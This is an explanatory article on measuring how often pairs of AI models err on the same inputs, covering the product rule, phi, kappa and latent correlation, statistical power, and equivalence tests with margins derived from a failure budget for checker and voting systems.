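# Measuring error correlation between AI models: sample sizes and statistical power needed to show that errors are not shared

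## What error correlation is and why combined models depend on it

Error correlation between AI models is their tendency to be wrong on the same inputs. It matters for any system that uses one model to make up for another's mistakes, because the second model helps only when it is right on inputs the first gets wrong. Accuracy scores don't measure error correlation, since two models with the same score may fail on the same inputs or on entirely different ones.

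Suppose two models, A and B, attempt the same set of items (test questions or cases with known correct answers), and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, meaning that A's failure on an item doesn't change the probability that B fails on it, both fail on 10% of 10% of items, which is 1%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both fail on 5.5%. Each model is as accurate as before, but the failures that neither can catch for the other are 5.5 times as common.

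The counts behind this fit in a two-by-two table. Here are 1,000 items with the correlation at 0.5, and in brackets the counts that independence would give:

| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 55 (10) | 45 (90) | 100 |
| A right | 45 (90) | 855 (810) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The totals give each model's *error rate*, the share of items it gets wrong. The top-left cell divided by 1,000 is the *joint error rate*, the share that both get wrong. Under independence, the joint error rate equals the product of the two error rates, which is called the *product rule*. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) defines independent failure by this rule. It also states the rule in counts, where the number of shared failures equals the number of tests one program fails times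 the number the other fails, divided by the total number of tests. Here that is 100 × 100 / 1,000, or 10 shared failures.

The correlation in the example is *phi*, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two models' records when each item scores 1 for wrong and 0 for right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write out how phi and the error rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ fix the joint error rate:

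$$\text{joint error rate} = p_A p_B + \phi\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

This formula is an identity, so it holds for any two right/wrong records. When both error rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, and each 0.1 increase in phi adds 0.9 percentage points to the joint failure rate. That rate can't exceed the error rate of the better model. For error rates of 10% and 5%, Gorbett and colleagues calculate a joint failure rate of 0.5% under independence and 5% at the maximum, a tenfold range with no change in either model's accuracy.

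Real pairs can sit a long way from the product rule. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, ran two sizes of the same open model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. The smaller model was wrong on 38.2% of the held-out questions and the larger on 31.1%. The larger model was right on 12.4% of questions that the smaller one missed, and wrong on 5.3% that the smaller one got right. Subtraction leaves 25.8% on which both were wrong, where the product rule predicts 11.9%, and phi works out at about 0.62. So a model that answers 69% of all questions correctly rescued only about a third of its sibling's failures. (These are siblings, and a high phi is no great surprise. Models from different developers may do better.)

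### Which systems rely on the product rule

Most arguments for using several models at once rely on the rule or something built on it. A majority vote of three independent models with 10% error rates is wrong on only 2.8% of items. A checker that reviews another model's work lets a mistake through when both are wrong, and the two error rates can be multiplied to get the rate of such mistakes if the errors are independent. A fallback model, which takes over when a cheaper one seems to have low confidence, is worth its cost only if it succeeds where the cheaper one fails. Panels of AI judges, which grade other models' outputs, rely on the same reasoning as majority votes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, list fact checking, code review and judging as common uses of fixed panels, and note that the classical guarantees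 for majority voting assume independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues observe that almost nobody tests whether a checker and the model it checks fail differently.

When tested, combined models usually improve much less than they would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 language-inference items to nine judges from seven model families, with individual error rates between 28% and 36%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In code generation, Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

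Shared errors also limit the benefit of using one model to check another or to serve as its fallback. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions, and measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the solver's unfiltered output. That gain shrank as solver and checker became more similar, and checking across model families beat self-checking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined a cheap judge that keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to a fallback judge. This system can be more accurate than the fallback alone only if the cheap judge keeps correct verdicts on cases the fallback would get wrong. No panel with a graded scale had more than 14 such cases.

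One thing the two-by-two table leaves out is whether two wrong answers match. For a yes/no question they must, but on a multiple-choice test two models can both fail and still disagree, which at least raises a flag. In practice they often pick the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a question on the Helm leaderboard they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On questions about Colombian law the figure was 87%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), and a 15-model majority vote scored 0.843 while the best single model scored 0.905. (Weak members outvoting a strong one can also drag a vote below its best member. Kohli's comparison with independence is cleaner on this point, because the prediction uses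 each judge's own error rates.)

### Sampling error, tests and power

A study can only estimate a rate such as the 1% or the 5.5% by counting shared failures on a finite set of items, and that count depends on which items the study happens to include.

Suppose A and B err independently at 10% each, and someone draws 100 fresh items. The expected number of shared failures is one, but 37% of such draws will contain none, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more. *Sampling error* is the gap between a sample's value and the true value, and the *standard error* is its typical size. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independently drawn items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every test score.

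If the pair shows a joint error rate of 5.5% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.72 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a *95% confidence interval*, here 4.1% to 6.9%. The 95% describes the procedure: across many repeated studies, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. With 100 items the standard error grows to 2.3 points, and an interval centred on 5.5% would run from 1% to 10%, all the way from independence to complete overlap. (The formula is also rough when the counts are this small.)

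A significance test of the same data starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the data might contradict. Here, the claim is that the errors are independent. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Three shared failures in 100 items give a p-value of 0.079, and four give 0.018. The usual convention is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so it takes at least four shared failures to conclude that the errors are correlated. A *false positive* is a rejection of a true null hypothesis, and this rule produces one 1.8% of the time when the errors are independent.

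*Power* is the probability that a study reaches its intended conclusion when that conclusion is true. If phi is really 0.5, the 100-item study finds four or more shared failures 81% of the time, which sounds respectable. Now let phi be 0.2. The joint error rate is 2.8%, nearly three times what the product rule allows, and the power drops to 31%. In other words, 69% of studies of this correlated pair would come back "not significant". An independent pair would produce that same verdict 98% of the time, so seeing it favours independence over a phi of 0.2 by a factor of only 1.4. That is hardly any evidence at all. (These figures treat the 10% error rates as known. A real test has to estimate them too.)

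It is also easy to read too much into a tiny p-value. An example comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the output is chosen by vote. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write a missile-launch decision routine and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the programmers. They tested 48 programs on a million random inputs. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. That excess is 29 standard deviations, with a p-value of around $10^{-187}$.

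These programs' failures are therefore not independent. But the p-value reflects the million inputs as well as the strength of the correlation, and it doesn't show whether voting is worthwhile. Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio of programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a voting trio. Part of that drop comes from one bad program, which accounts for 56% of all the single-program failures and is outvoted in any trio with two sound members. Voting removed the failures unique to one program, but the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, nearly all of the 429 where failures coincided.

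### Three sources of chance

In the 100-item example, only the items varied. In a real study, the sampled items, the answer each model happens to give, and the choice of models can all vary. A standard error covers only the sources of variation that the analyst allowed for, so a narrow confidence interval can accurately reflect one source while leaving out the others.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. Whether this is appropriate depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates for the wider universe need wider intervals, and two models can differ reliably on the benchmark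 but not on that universe. The same distinction applies to joint errors. Saying that models failed together on 55 of these 1,000 items involves no uncertainty from sampling the items, but predicting that they will fail together on about 5.5% of next month's inputs does.

A *run* is one attempt by a model at an item. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that when a model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation between runs prediction noise and the variation from which items are drawn data noise, and finds that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons of models. Model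 A's 10% error rate could mean that it always fails the same 100 items out of 1,000, or that it fails every item one time in ten. A single run per item gives about the same error rate in both cases.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third. Sampling more answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

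Models can make errors on the same items even when their runs are random and separate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. Measured relative to the average error on the item, two sampled answers were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032), as independent sampling implies. But across items, the average errors of two different models correlated at 0.83, or around 0.65 with methods that reduce the influence of extreme items.

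Repeated runs of one model are an even poorer substitute for different models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, including three sampled runs per item. The median correlation between runs of the same model was 1.00, measured on the hidden scores that would produce the observed votes. Taking the majority of three runs gave almost no improvement.

If the claim is about models in general, or about pairs from different developers, the models are also a sample, and usually a small one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than about five independent models as descriptions of those models only. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) offers a partial check for larger sets. It resamples its 26 to 29 models with replacement 10,000 times to see whether the result holds. This tests how much the finding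 depends on particular models, though it can't add models that nobody tested. Kohli's intervals for nine judges come from resampling only the items and, as Kohli says, apply to those judges on that dataset. A single pair of models can't be resampled this way, and testing it on a million items would estimate its correlation precisely without showing the correlation for any other pair.

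## Stating the claim and the largest correlation that can be tolerated

A small study can easily miss a real correlation, so finding no significant correlation doesn't show that errors are unshared. Medical researchers have long made the same mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A sample-size calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the investigators enrolled only 100. That gave them a 5% chance of getting a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

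Smaller studies are more likely to miss a real correlation. Goertzen and Cribbie (2010), in *Detecting a lack of association*, simulated studies of two variables with a true correlation of 0.2. The correlation was missed in 71% of studies with 50 observations and in about half of those with 100. With three observations, almost every pair of variables would pass as unrelated. So anyone who treats a non-significant test as proof that errors are not shared is more likely to reach that conclusion by testing fewer items, even though fewer items provide weaker evidence.

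### Three claims about shared errors

A study of shared errors might set out to support any of three claims:

- The errors are exactly independent, so phi is zero.
- Phi, or the joint error rate, lies below a stated limit, the *tolerance margin*.
- This pair of models shares fewer errors than some other pair.

No amount of data can establish exact independence. A finite sample that fits a phi of 0 also fits values close to 0, such as 0.001, and more items only narrow the range. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) makes the general point that statistics can't support an effect of exactly zero but can reject effects large enough to matter. A Bayesian analysis can give exact independence a probability, but only if the analyst starts by assigning some probability to a phi of exactly zero, which seems hard to defend for two models that learned from much the same text. In practice, a system only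 needs its models to share few enough failures, and data can establish that by ruling out every phi above the margin.

Data can also show that one pair of models shares fewer errors than another, but this may not settle whether to use either pair. Suppose all four models have a 10% error rate, and phi is 0.5 for one pair and 0.3 for the other. Both models in a pair will then be wrong together on 5.5% of items in the first pair and 3.7% in the second. If the system can tolerate a joint error rate of only 2%, neither pair is acceptable.

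A lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared failures. Suppose the main model has a 10% error rate. If a checker also has a 10% error rate and phi is 0.3, both fail on 3.7% of items. If the checker has a 20% error rate and phi is only 0.15, both fail on 3.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models judging true and false statements, using simple classifiers, or probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, that share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

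They also report that, with either probe, their data rule out an average cross-family reduction of more than 1.8 percentage points. This is more useful than a p-value because someone who needs a reduction of five points can see that switching families is unlikely to deliver it, at least among models like these.

### From a failure budget to a margin

The margin should come from what the system has to achieve. Suppose model A answers 50,000 customer queries a month, model B answers the same queries as a check, and staff resolve every case where the two disagree. The operator can absorb 1,000 wrong answers a month that slip past both models. That is a *failure budget* of 2%, and it sets the tolerated joint error rate, $J$. (Counting every joint error as a slip is slightly cautious, since two wrong answers may differ and raise a flag.)

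The largest acceptable phi follows from rearranging the formula for the joint error rate:

$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{J - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

When both models have 10% error rates, independent errors would coincide in 1% of cases, which is half of the budget. The margin is (0.02 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.11. When both have 5% error rates, independent errors would coincide in only 0.25% of cases, and the margin is (0.02 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or about 0.37. Halving the error rates more than triples the largest correlation that can be tolerated.

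| Error rate of each model | Largest phi if J is 2% | Largest phi if J is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 8% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 12% | 0.05 | below 0 |
| 15% | below 0 | below 0 |

Where the table gives "below 0", even independent errors would exceed the budget, and the operator needs better models more than a better measurement of correlation. Two models with 2% error rates can't exceed a 2% budget, however correlated their errors are. The same formula applies to unequal error rates. If a model has a 10% error rate and its checker has a 20% error rate, both will fail on 2% of items when their errors are independent, so any positive correlation would exceed a 2% budget. The margin covers every shared failure, including those that happen only because some items are hard for all models.

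Fixing the margin as a joint error rate is safer than fixing it as a phi, because the budget determines the joint error rate directly. If the two models turn out to have 12% error rates instead of the expected 10%, a phi of 0.11 corresponds to a joint error rate of 2.6%, well over budget. Lakens similarly notes that the same standardized effect size bound can correspond to different raw differences in different studies, and that researchers who don't want that should set the bound in raw units.

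Margins borrowed from convention have the same problem. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.1 small. If two models each have a 10% error rate, that correlation nearly doubles their joint error rate, from the 1% expected under independence to 1.9%. If each has a 1% error rate, it multiplies the joint error rate by about 11, from 0.01% to 0.11%. Shishkina, Farmus and Cribbie (2018), in *Testing for a lack of relationship among categorical variables*, used a bound of 0.40 in some of their simulations, to match a published default for a different measure. That bound may suit some psychological research, but for two models with 10% error rates it would allow a joint error rate of 4.6%.

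Deriving a margin also requires checking the algebra. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 3.4 failures per million for a voting panel of AI agents. Its formula assumes that all agents succeed or fail together in a fraction of cases equal to the correlation, and err independently in the rest. For 11 agents with 5% error rates, the paper gives the largest tolerable correlation as about 0.99. That can't be right, because by the paper's own calculation it takes 13 such agents to meet the target even when errors are independent. The paper's expression for the tolerance is one minus the correct one. Solving its formula for 13 agents gives a largest tolerable correlation of about 0.00005.

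The mistake matters because they report a correlation of about 0.08 between model families and judge it well below the tolerance. At 0.08, their formula predicts roughly 4,000 failures per million. Other patterns of shared failure would give different numbers, but none would justify a tolerance of 0.99. Putting a proposed margin back into the formula and checking that the result matches the failure budget would catch this kind of mistake.

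### How an equivalence test works

An *equivalence test* reverses the ordinary significance test. Its null hypothesis is that the correlation is too large, and we conclude that the correlation is small enough only if the data let us reject that hypothesis. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to rely on the models failing separately.

Lakens sets out the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.11, it goes like this:

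1. Set an upper bound of +0.11 and a lower bound of −0.11.
2. Suppose that phi is really +0.11 or more. Reject this if a sample correlation as low as the observed one would then turn up less than 5% of the time.
3. Suppose that phi is really −0.11 or less. Reject this if a sample correlation as high as the observed one would then turn up less than 5% of the time.
4. Conclude that phi lies between the bounds only if both tests reject.

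The risk of wrongly concluding that the correlation is small enough stays at 5% even with two tests. Phi can't be above +0.11 and below −0.11 at once, so at most one of the tests can wrongly reject its supposition.

A confidence interval gives the same decision as the two tests. Each test allows a 5% error on its own side, so the matching interval is the 90% one, and all of it must lie inside the bounds. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter and requires the 95% interval to lie inside the bounds, which lowers the error allowed on each side to 2.5%.

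For a checker or a fallback model, only positive correlation does harm, because a negative phi means the models fail together less often than the product rule predicts. Step 3 is then unnecessary, and the rule requires only that the upper confidence limit lie below the margin. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The two-sided version still makes sense for someone who uses the product rule as an estimate and needs it to be accurate in both directions.

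Shishkina and colleagues recommend a version for tables of counts, in which the upper confidence limit of the statistic Cramér's V must lie below the bound. In a two-by-two table, V is the absolute value of phi, so a pair could fail this test because of a negative correlation, even though a negative correlation is helpful.

The one-sided test also works directly on the joint error rate. Suppose the budget is 2%, both models have known error rates of 10%, and the study has 1,000 items. Independence predicts 10 shared failures and the budget allows 20. Testing each figure at the 5% level, with exact probabilities, gives these verdicts:

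| Shared failures in 1,000 items | Is the correlation significant? | Is the joint error rate shown to be below 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | No | Yes |
| 13 to 15 | No | No |
| 16 or more | Yes | No |

The result in the middle row is usually misread. Fourteen shared failures would count as "no significant correlation", but the upper limit for the joint error rate is about 2.2%, which is over budget. The study therefore hasn't settled whether the true rate is within budget.

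Errors can also be correlated but still within the tolerable limit. If the limit is a joint error rate of 2%, 150 shared failures in 10,000 items is clear evidence against both independence, which predicts 100, and a joint error rate at the limit, which predicts 200.

A small study may be unable to pass whatever it finds. With 100 items, even zero shared failures leave an upper limit of 3% on the rate of shared failures. By contrast, a small study passes the significance test almost automatically. In Goertzen and Cribbie's simulations of truly unrelated variables, equivalence tests with bounds of ±0.1 never succeeded with 100 observations but succeeded about 87% of the time with 1,000.

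Poor work makes a false "equivalent" more likely in an equivalence test, a weakness that an ordinary test for a difference lacks. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial too crude to detect real differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. Phi has the same problem. Random grading mistakes, for instance, pull it towards zero and can make a correlated pair of models look uncorrelated.

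### Whether the margin is arbitrary

A natural objection is that someone had to pick the 0.11, and that a different choice could have reversed the verdict. For much of psychology the objection has force. Lakens notes that psychological theories rarely specify which effects are too small to matter, and suggests as a fallback the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. That would be a poor rule for a safety check, because the team with the fewest test items would get the loosest margin. (Lakens does point out that very wide bounds at least make plain how little such a study can show.)

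A failure budget is a better basis for the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, advises tying the margin to a substantive criterion such as a service agreement, which is easier to defend than a round number. In the customer-query example, the 0.11 is calculated from the error rates and the limit of 1,000 failures a month.

This still requires some judgement, because someone chose 1,000, and choosing 500 would have made the margin zero. But the operator has to make that choice anyway when deciding whether to run the system, and people who know nothing about phi can debate it in terms of wrong answers and their consequences.

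Another response is to let the reader choose the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin that its data support instead of testing against a chosen one. For the joint error rate, that margin is the upper confidence limit. Ten shared failures in 1,000 items would support any margin above about 1.7%, so an operator with a 2% budget could accept the result, but one with a 1% budget could not. A report can easily include this figure alongside the verdict, but the figure can't replace a budget, because without one there is no way to decide whether 1.7% is good enough.

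### Fixing the margin before seeing the data

If a team can choose its margin after seeing the results, it can always pick one just outside the confidence interval, so every pair will pass. Even a small increase in the margin makes a wrong pass more likely. Suppose a pair's true joint error rate is exactly 2%, so it should not pass, and the study has 1,000 items. With the margin fixed at 2%, the pair wrongly passes about 4% of the time. If the team raises the margin to 2.5% whenever the pair narrowly fails, the chance rises to about 22%.

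The temptation is strong because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of items needed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to reduce running costs, performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, but the claimants gave readers no standard to check them against.

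Researchers sometimes have innocent reasons for setting a margin after they have seen the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of tool-calling language models, adopted a reviewer's suggested margin of ±7 percentage points after its researchers had inspected the main results. All five intervals they checked fell inside the margin, but they labelled the analysis exploratory and noted that nobody had independently established seven points as negligible. A team in that position can still get a proper test by keeping the new margin and drawing fresh items.

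The team should write down in advance the tolerated joint error rate, the confidence level, whether the test is one-sided, and, if the claim concerns phi, the formula that converts the tolerated joint error rate into a margin for phi. If the models' error rates differ from those planned, the formula will give a different permitted phi for the same tolerated joint error rate.

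## Choosing a statistic for shared errors

Researchers report shared errors using at least eight different statistics, which can give values as far apart as 0.03, 0.22, 0.46 and 0.86 on the same 1,000 items. All four values can be correct because the statistics measure different things, so a tolerance margin set for one statistic can't be applied to another.

Suppose models A and B attempt 1,000 items with these results:

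| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 30 (*a*) | 70 (*b*) | 100 |
| A right | 70 (*c*) | 830 (*d*) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each model has a 10% error rate. If their errors were independent, they would fail together on about 10 items instead of 30. Writing *n* for the total, the usual statistics are:

| Statistic | Formula | Value | Value if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
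| Raw agreement | (*a* + *d*) / *n* | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Joint error rate | *a* / *n* | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B's error rate when A errs | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Phi | (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a*+*b*)(*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)] | 0.22 | 0 |
| Kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.22 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | *ad* / *bc* | 5.1 | 1 |
| Overlap of error sets | *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
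| Latent correlation | no simple formula | 0.46 | 0 |

Raw agreement is the fraction of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. It mostly reflects accuracy. Two independent models with 10% error rates agree on 82% of items, mostly because both are usually right, and with 1% error rates they would agree on 98%. A value of 0.86 therefore doesn't show that two models are near-duplicates.

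Dividing the joint error rate by A's error rate gives B's error rate when A errs. This is the natural statistic for someone who already runs A and wants to use B as a checker. B misses three in ten of A's mistakes, although its overall error rate suggests it would miss only one in ten. When the two models' overall error rates differ, B's error rate on A's mistakes won't match A's error rate on B's mistakes.

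Kappa began as a measure of how consistently two people classify the same cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) adapted it to compare the mistakes of image classifiers and people, under the name error consistency. With the two accuracies here, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which leaves 0.18 of possible agreement beyond chance. These models' agreement is 0.04 above chance, so kappa is 0.04/0.18 = 0.22.

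Phi is also 0.22, which is no coincidence. With $J$ for the observed joint error rate, kappa has nearly the same form as phi:

$$\kappa = \frac{J - p_A p_B}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)\bigr]}$$

Phi has the same numerator as kappa but a different denominator. The two are equal when the models' error rates are equal, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero.

The odds ratio compares B's odds of failing in two situations. When A is wrong, the odds are 30 to 70. When A is right, they are 70 to 830, and the first odds are 5.1 times the second. Its main attraction is that it survives lopsided sampling. Suppose a team keeps all 100 of A's failures but only a random 100 of A's 900 successes. The odds ratio stays at about 5.1, while phi rises to 0.28 and the joint error rate jumps from 3% to 15%. (B's error rate when A errs also survives, since it uses only A's failures.)

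The overlap of error sets, or Jaccard index, is the number of items both models missed divided by the number at least one model missed. It is easy to explain, but its expected value for independent models depends on their error rates. That value is 0.05 when both models have 10% error rates and 0.33 when both have 50% error rates. An overlap of 0.18 reported without error rates could therefore mean more or less sharing than chance.

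### How unequal error rates limit phi and kappa

People tend to read a correlation as if it could always reach 1. Phi can do so only when the two error rates are equal. Suppose A has a 5% error rate and B a 20% error rate. Even if B fails on every item that A fails, the joint error rate is only 5%, and

$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.20}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.46$$

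At the other extreme, the models never fail together, so the numerator is 0 − 0.01 and phi is about −0.11. Phi for this pair can therefore range only from about −0.11 to 0.46.

Geirhos and colleagues give the corresponding limits for kappa. Observed agreement is at most 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies (0.85 here) and at least the sum of the accuracies minus 1 (0.75). Chance agreement is 0.77, so kappa must lie between −0.09 and 0.35. They also derive looser limits from chance agreement alone, which run from −0.15 to 1 when it is 0.77. The upper limit is 1 because two models that each err on about 13% of items would have the same chance agreement and could err on exactly the same items. The tighter limits are better when both error rates are known.

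Phi's ceiling can reverse a comparison between pairs. Suppose models A and B have error rates of 5% and 20% and a phi of 0.46, the maximum for those rates, while in a second pair both models have error rates of 10% and phi is 0.50. The first pair has a slightly lower phi, but its model B is useless as a backup because it fails every time A does. In the second pair, B is correct on 45% of A's failures.

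Phi also has a lower limit that depends on the error rates. When errors are rare, phi can be only slightly below zero even if two models never err on the same item, so a value such as −0.5 is unattainable.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that phi's ceiling disqualifies it as a measure of dependence. In one of their examples, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated ones. Phi is only 0.23, which most readers would call weak. They prefer measures that reach 1 whenever the rarer event happens only alongside the more common one. One such measure, Cole's coefficient, divides the excess of joint events over chance by the largest excess that the two rates allow. It is 0.83 for the smallpox data and 1 for the pair with 5% and 20% error rates and complete overlap.

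Their objection seems right if the question is whether two models find the same items hard. It is less convincing if the question is how reliable a system is, because phi's ceiling reflects a real limit on joint failures. A model with a 5% error rate can't fail together with another model on more than 5% of items. Requiring a measure that can reach 1 also doesn't settle which one to use. Cole's coefficient, latent correlation and Yule's Q (a rescaled odds ratio) all meet the criteria that Pohle and colleagues set, but in the 1,000-item table their values are 0.22, 0.46 and 0.67 respectively.

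Such limits affect the best-known use of kappa. Geirhos and colleagues showed ten people and a range of image classifiers 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted the shape as the right answer. The people were right on 62% to 86% of the pictures, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was right on 18%. Kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that people and classifiers very likely use different strategies.

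With accuracies that far apart, though, kappa between ResNet-50 and a person could reach only about 0.12 on average, and the observed 0.068 is more than half of that. The conclusion may still be correct, since Geirhos and colleagues found a similar gap on ordinary photographs, where people and classifiers had similar accuracy. But the contrast between 0.068 and 0.331 exaggerates the difference. As they point out, kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it.

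Kappa also has a misleading zero. Suppose B makes no errors at all. The models then agree on exactly the items that A gets right, so observed agreement equals A's accuracy. Chance agreement equals A's accuracy as well, because B is always right. The difference between them is zero, and so is kappa, whatever A's error rate. Phi has no value in this case, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. (The same happens to kappa if both models are perfect.)

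A kappa of zero can mean that the models fail independently or that one of them made no errors in the sample. The two are easy to confuse in a small study. A model with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 items, and its kappa would then be zero with any model that made at least one error on those items.

Phi and kappa are unstable for near-perfect models, even those that make a few errors. If each model misses 10 of 1,000 items, one additional shared failure raises both statistics by 0.10. In the running table, where each model misses 100 items, it raises them by 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues attribute kappa's instability to its denominator, which shrinks towards zero as chance agreement approaches 1.

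### Latent correlation

Latent correlation, which statisticians call tetrachoric correlation, is meant to remove the effect of error rates. It assumes that each model has a hidden, continuous score for how hard each item is for that model, and that the model errs when the score passes a cutoff. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the latent correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores.

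A model with a low error rate has a higher cutoff. If two models rank items identically by difficulty, but one fails the hardest 1% and the other the hardest 50%, their phi is only 0.10, while their latent correlation is 1. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses latent correlation for this reason. It compares models' yes/no judgements of their own confidence, and models with similar difficulty rankings can still answer "yes" at very different rates.

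Solving for the latent correlation in the 1,000-item table takes three steps:

1. Set the cutoffs from the error rates. A normal score exceeds 1.28 in 10% of cases, so both cutoffs are 1.28.
2. Pick a trial value of $\rho$ and calculate the probability that both scores exceed 1.28. It is 1.0% for a correlation of 0, 1.7% for 0.2, 2.7% for 0.4 and 3.2% for 0.5.
3. Adjust the trial value until the probability matches the observed joint error rate. At 0.46 it is 3.0%.

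Software finds the same correlation by maximum likelihood. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-step version. The first step estimates the cutoffs from the totals, with a small correction to keep them finite, and the second finds the correlation that makes the four observed counts most probable. The paper correlates test items across models instead of models across items, but the calculation is the same. Once the cutoffs are fixed, the correlation is the only free number left in a two-by-two table, so the best-fitting value reproduces the joint error rate exactly.

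The result is a latent correlation, not a correlation between the errors themselves, so it shouldn't be used in formulas written for phi. Putting 0.46 into the formula for the joint error rate would give 5.1% instead of the true 3%. Margins set in terms of phi also need to be converted to latent correlations. In the customer-query example, where both models had 10% error rates and the system could tolerate a phi of 0.11, the equivalent latent correlation is 0.26.

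The gap between the two scales widens as errors become rarer. Here are four pairs of models, all with a latent correlation of 0.46:

| Error rate of each model | Phi | Joint error rate | Multiple of the product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 15% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.11% | 11 |

When two scores are only moderately correlated, an item with an extreme score for A usually has a less extreme score for B. This hardly matters when the cutoff is in the middle of the distribution, but when only the top 1% of scores pass, most items that pass for A fall short for B. The two models then make errors on mostly different items, and phi falls even though the relation between the hidden scores hasn't changed.

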